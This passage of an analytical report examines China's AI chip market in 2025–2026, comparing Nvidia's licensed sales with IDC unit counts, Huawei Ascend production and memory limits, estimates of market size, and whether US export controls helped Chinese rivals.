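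Smuggled chips create a similar gap. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If a third of them did, they would be worth more than all the Hopper chips Nvidia sold to China under licence in 2026. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips, and the Reuters review found no link between Megaspeed and the projects identified in the review.

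Estimates of what Chinese users received can therefore differ greatly from Nvidia's accounts. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. But the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, when the company was reporting little or no H200 revenue from the country. Both could be right, because IDC was counting chips while Nvidia was counting licensed sales. The IDC figure could include less powerful cards that need no licence, stock that distributors already held, and restricted chips that reached China through other countries. The Nvidia chips that Chinese customers obtained were therefore worth at least as much as Nvidia's licensed sales, and may have been worth several times more.

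## How fast did Chinese chips grow, and how large did the market become?

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerators in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and in the first half of 2026 they outsold Nvidia and AMD combined in China. Sales in dollars are harder to estimate. The most detailed outside estimate valued Chinese demand at $37 billion in 2025.

### What Chinese chipmakers produced

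IDC publishes the most complete unit counts. It recorded more than 2.7 million accelerators shipped in China in 2024, about 820,000 of them from Chinese brands. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reported a total of about 4 million for 2025. The count in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) implies a total of about 2 million for the first half of 2026. Total shipments had therefore stopped growing, but Chinese brands shipped more than 1.2 million chips in those six months, more than in all of 2024.

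| Supplier | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend) | 812,000 | 572,000 | $7.5 billion in 2025; $12 billion expected in 2026 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 | – |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | 6–7 billion yuan in 2025 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | – |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | about 60,000 | Mostly from general-purpose processors |
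| MetaX | about 66,000 | – | 1.6–1.7 billion yuan in 2025 |
| Moore Threads | – | – | About 1.5 billion yuan in 2025; 1.7 billion in first half of 2026 |

The approximate shipments come from rounded market shares. The 2025 revenue figures for Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads are forecasts the companies gave investors in January 2026. Cambricon forecast five to six times its 2024 revenue of 1.17 billion yuan, while MetaX expected its revenue to have more than doubled and Moore Threads expected its revenue to have more than tripled. Moore Threads' revenue grew another 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), but was only $257 million for those six months.

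Huawei accounts for far more of the total. Its revenue figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, which says Huawei based its 2026 forecast on existing orders. Dividing revenue by shipments gives about $9,200 per Ascend in 2025, and Cambricon's figures give $7,000 to $8,500 per card. A typical Chinese accelerator therefore seems to have sold for well under the $12,000 to $15,000 that distributors paid for an H20.

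Huawei shipped up to 90% more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but perhaps only 12% to 25% more than in the second half of 2025, when it shipped about 500,000.

Unit counts also mix strong and weak chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million "high-end" accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, so a little under half of the Chinese cards IDC counted that year would not have qualified as high-end.

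### What limits production

An advanced accelerator combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the die. US controls restrict China's access to both and to the machines that make them.

Analysts disagree about what most limits the supply of Chinese AI chips. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (a report on Chinese AI chips) named chip manufacturing and advanced packaging, which joins the die to its memory, as the main bottlenecks in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected manufacturing to be less of a problem. It estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In its baseline forecast, Ascend chips would need at most 20,000.

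Memory is probably the tighter limit in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends this year, split roughly as follows:

- 750,000 use a slower type of memory instead of HBM.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Only about one chip in six has Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so later growth depends heavily on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Huawei has to share CXMT's output with other chip designers.

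Manufacturing still affects how Huawei designs its chips. Many of the logic dies in its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

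Software is the other weakness. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has been used and refined far more than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

### How Ascend compares with the H20 and H200

The H200 calculates as fast as the older H100, so Epoch AI's speed comparisons with the H100 also apply to the H200. The memory figures for the Nvidia chips come from Nvidia's specifications.

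| Chip | Computing speed (H200 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.8 (0.6 in use) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | up to 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers for the 910C's speed in use. All the other speeds are theoretical maximums, and Epoch AI's production estimates imply the 910C's maximum of 0.8. The older 910C is therefore faster than the 950, probably because Huawei made the 950's dies much smaller.

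Every recent Ascend calculates at least three times as fast as the H20, which supports Kress's remark that Chinese competition had hurt H20 sales. But memory bandwidth also matters, because a model repeatedly reads its stored parameters while generating an answer. The 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, has less than half the H20's bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the earlier stage of inference, when the model processes the user's input. The 950DT matches the H20's bandwidth, but Huawei did not plan to release it until the last quarter of 2026.

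Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in a standard Nvidia rack. This raises total computing power, but it takes more electricity and networking equipment, and the software has to keep all those chips busy.

### Did Nvidia fall from 95% to 50% to zero?

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. In October 2025 he said it was zero.

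Huang's 95% figure for Nvidia's share is hard to check for 2021, but it would have been out of date by 2023, when Bernstein put Chinese suppliers at 17% of the market, leaving at most 83% for Nvidia. His 50% was a good estimate for 2025. IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% for the whole year, and TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported a Bernstein figure of 54%. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* reported that Bernstein later lowered its figure to about 40%.

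Huang's figure of zero does not fit IDC's numbers. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, so it must have shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from the 2.2 million for the full year leaves about a million in the second half, when the company reported almost no H20 sales in China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) pointed out that IDC did not say which products it was counting or whether they included the restricted B200 and B300 chips. Huang's figure is therefore about right only for licensed sales.

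Huawei ranks ahead of Nvidia when analysts measure computing power instead of the number of chips. If all 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 had been as fast as an H20, they would have equalled about 330,000 H200s. Huawei's 812,000 chips would have equalled about 650,000 H200s at the 910C's theoretical speed. Both assumptions are crude because the two companies sold a mix of products. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power. That analysis excludes smuggled chips, which could put Nvidia back in front. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

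Revenue share depends on price as well as the number of chips sold. A $27,000 H200 counts as one chip in IDC's data but brings in as much money as three Ascends. Nvidia's share should therefore be higher in dollars than in units when it can sell its better chips, and lower when it can sell only cheap ones.

Estimates for 2026 differ by more than prices can easily explain. In December 2025 Bernstein expected Nvidia to have 8% of the market in 2026, but IDC later counted 34% of units in the first half. *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, projected a 50% domestic share for 2026. By June 2026 TrendForce expected Chinese chip suppliers to have 56% and chips that internet companies design themselves to have 23%, leaving 21% for all foreign suppliers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).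 In August it cut the foreign share to 10% (MPAK, 2026, *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia*). The most likely explanation for the gap with IDC is that Bernstein and TrendForce leave out many of the Nvidia cards that IDC includes.

### How large the market was in dollars

Bernstein's model is the most useful comparison with Huang's $50 billion because it covers accelerators from all suppliers. According to Diakov's summary, the model puts demand at $37 billion in 2025, $69 billion in 2027 and $88 billion in 2028. Growth at a steady rate from 2025 to 2027 would put 2026 demand at about $50 billion.

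In the forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, gotodistance lists Bernstein's projections for Chinese supply as $16 billion in 2025 and $19 billion in 2026. Bernstein expected Nvidia and AMD to have a combined 20% of the 2026 market, so $19 billion would be the other 80% and total sales would be about $24 billion. Huawei's expected $12 billion is half of that total, which matches the share Bernstein gave it. On this reading, Bernstein expected suppliers to meet only about half of Chinese demand in 2026.

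| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's August estimate, with 50% growth | $50 billion | $75 billion | Nvidia's opportunity |
| Bernstein, demand | $37 billion | about $50 billion, interpolated | What customers want from all suppliers |
| Bernstein, implied sales | $28–37 billion | about $24 billion | What suppliers can deliver |

The forum post that gives the lower figure for 2025 sales, $16 billion, also gives Chinese companies 58% of the market. That would leave about 40% for Nvidia, in line with Bernstein's later estimate. All of these numbers are secondhand. The 2026 supply figure already looks too low, because Bernstein projected growth of $3 billion for the whole Chinese industry, while Huawei alone expected its revenue to rise by $4.5 billion.

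IDC counted 4 million chips sold in 2025, so a $50 billion market would require an average price of $12,500. Since Chinese chips sold for much less, Nvidia's 2.2 million cards would have had to average nearly $15,000, the top of the range for an H20. That is possible only if few of them were weaker cards or many were expensive restricted chips. A $75 billion market in 2026 would require an average of almost $19,000 if shipments continue at the first-half pace. More H200s in the second half would raise the average, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter would not raise it by much.

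The headline of the Tom's Hardware article on Huawei puts the market at $67 billion by 2030, less than Bernstein expects for 2027. Reaching that from $37 billion in 2025 would take growth of about 13% a year, far below Huang's 50%.

Cheap domestic chips reduce the market's size in dollars. A customer who replaces an H200 with two Ascend chips gets at least the same theoretical speed for about $18,000 instead of $27,000. The computing power sold in China each year could therefore grow much faster than the amount spent on it.

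Chips that companies design for themselves have a smaller effect. Alibaba and Baidu may not pay market price for the chips they make for their own data centres, so estimates based on sales revenue may miss them. Their chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, shipped 381,000 cards in 2025, including those sold to outside customers. At $9,000 each, these cards would be worth about $3.4 billion, or 9% of Bernstein's $37 billion.

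Computing power obtained outside official channels could add much more. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the smuggled chips would have cost about $18 billion at H200 prices, although buyers acquired them over several years. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At Huang's $35 billion per gigawatt, that would be over $50 billion of Nvidia equipment. This total is also cumulative, and Huang's ratio probably overstates the cost of older chips.

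Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's computing power. Counts of chips shipped to China exclude those rented overseas. Every 100,000 H200s that Chinese customers rent overseas represent $2.7 billion of hardware, at least some of which would otherwise have been sold in China. Including rentals therefore brings the estimate of Chinese demand closer to Huang's, though Nvidia was already earning some of that money from sales outside China.

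### Did export controls build up Nvidia's rivals?

Huang said that US policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chipmakers grew fastest after the controls tightened, but the Chinese government had wanted a domestic chip industry for much longer. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole.

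Those efforts had not won Chinese suppliers much of the market by 2023. Private companies preferred Nvidia, and they still did when they ordered two million H200s at the end of 2025. In a Bloomberg survey that TrendForce summarised, Chinese executives expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%. Without US controls, Huawei would probably have found it much harder to sell to these customers. Bernstein similarly wrote that the controls had created a "unique opportunity" for Chinese vendors because they did not have to compete with the best foreign chips.

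Beijing's buying rules gave domestic suppliers more dependable customers. Khaleej Times reported that the central government began a new round of AI infrastructure spending in 2025, and that many of the local computing centres built under it had implicit instructions to buy Chinese. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Officials also told technology companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, which affects private buyers who would otherwise choose Nvidia and pushes some of their demand into the rental market abroad.

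US controls did more than Beijing to displace Nvidia up to July 2025, and Beijing did more afterwards, but the two causes are linked. Chinese officials had stronger reasons to require domestic chips once Washington showed it could cut off the supply, and Huang can fairly count that as a harmful effect of the controls. But Beijing was already paying to replace foreign chips, so it might have introduced similar rules as soon as Huawei's products were good enough.

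A bigger problem for Huang's claim is supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, removing Nvidia cannot increase its sales much until it can produce more. Bernstein expected China's chip shortage to last through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia does worldwide. US restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment help keep Huawei's output low, so export controls as a whole have held the company back, even if the ban on Nvidia's chips has helped it find customers.

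The benefit to Huawei may come later. Guaranteed demand lets it invest in new products with less risk, and every Chinese developer who has to use Ascend helps find faults in its CANN software. Epoch AI considers this feedback a plausible way for CANN to become competitive, but says it has barely begun and Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can. Bernstein projects that Chinese output will reach $91 billion in 2028, slightly more than domestic demand. If that happens, Huawei will have chips to spare for export, and the foreign competition that Huang warned about could become serious. Epoch AI's memory estimates make such a rapid increase look doubtful.
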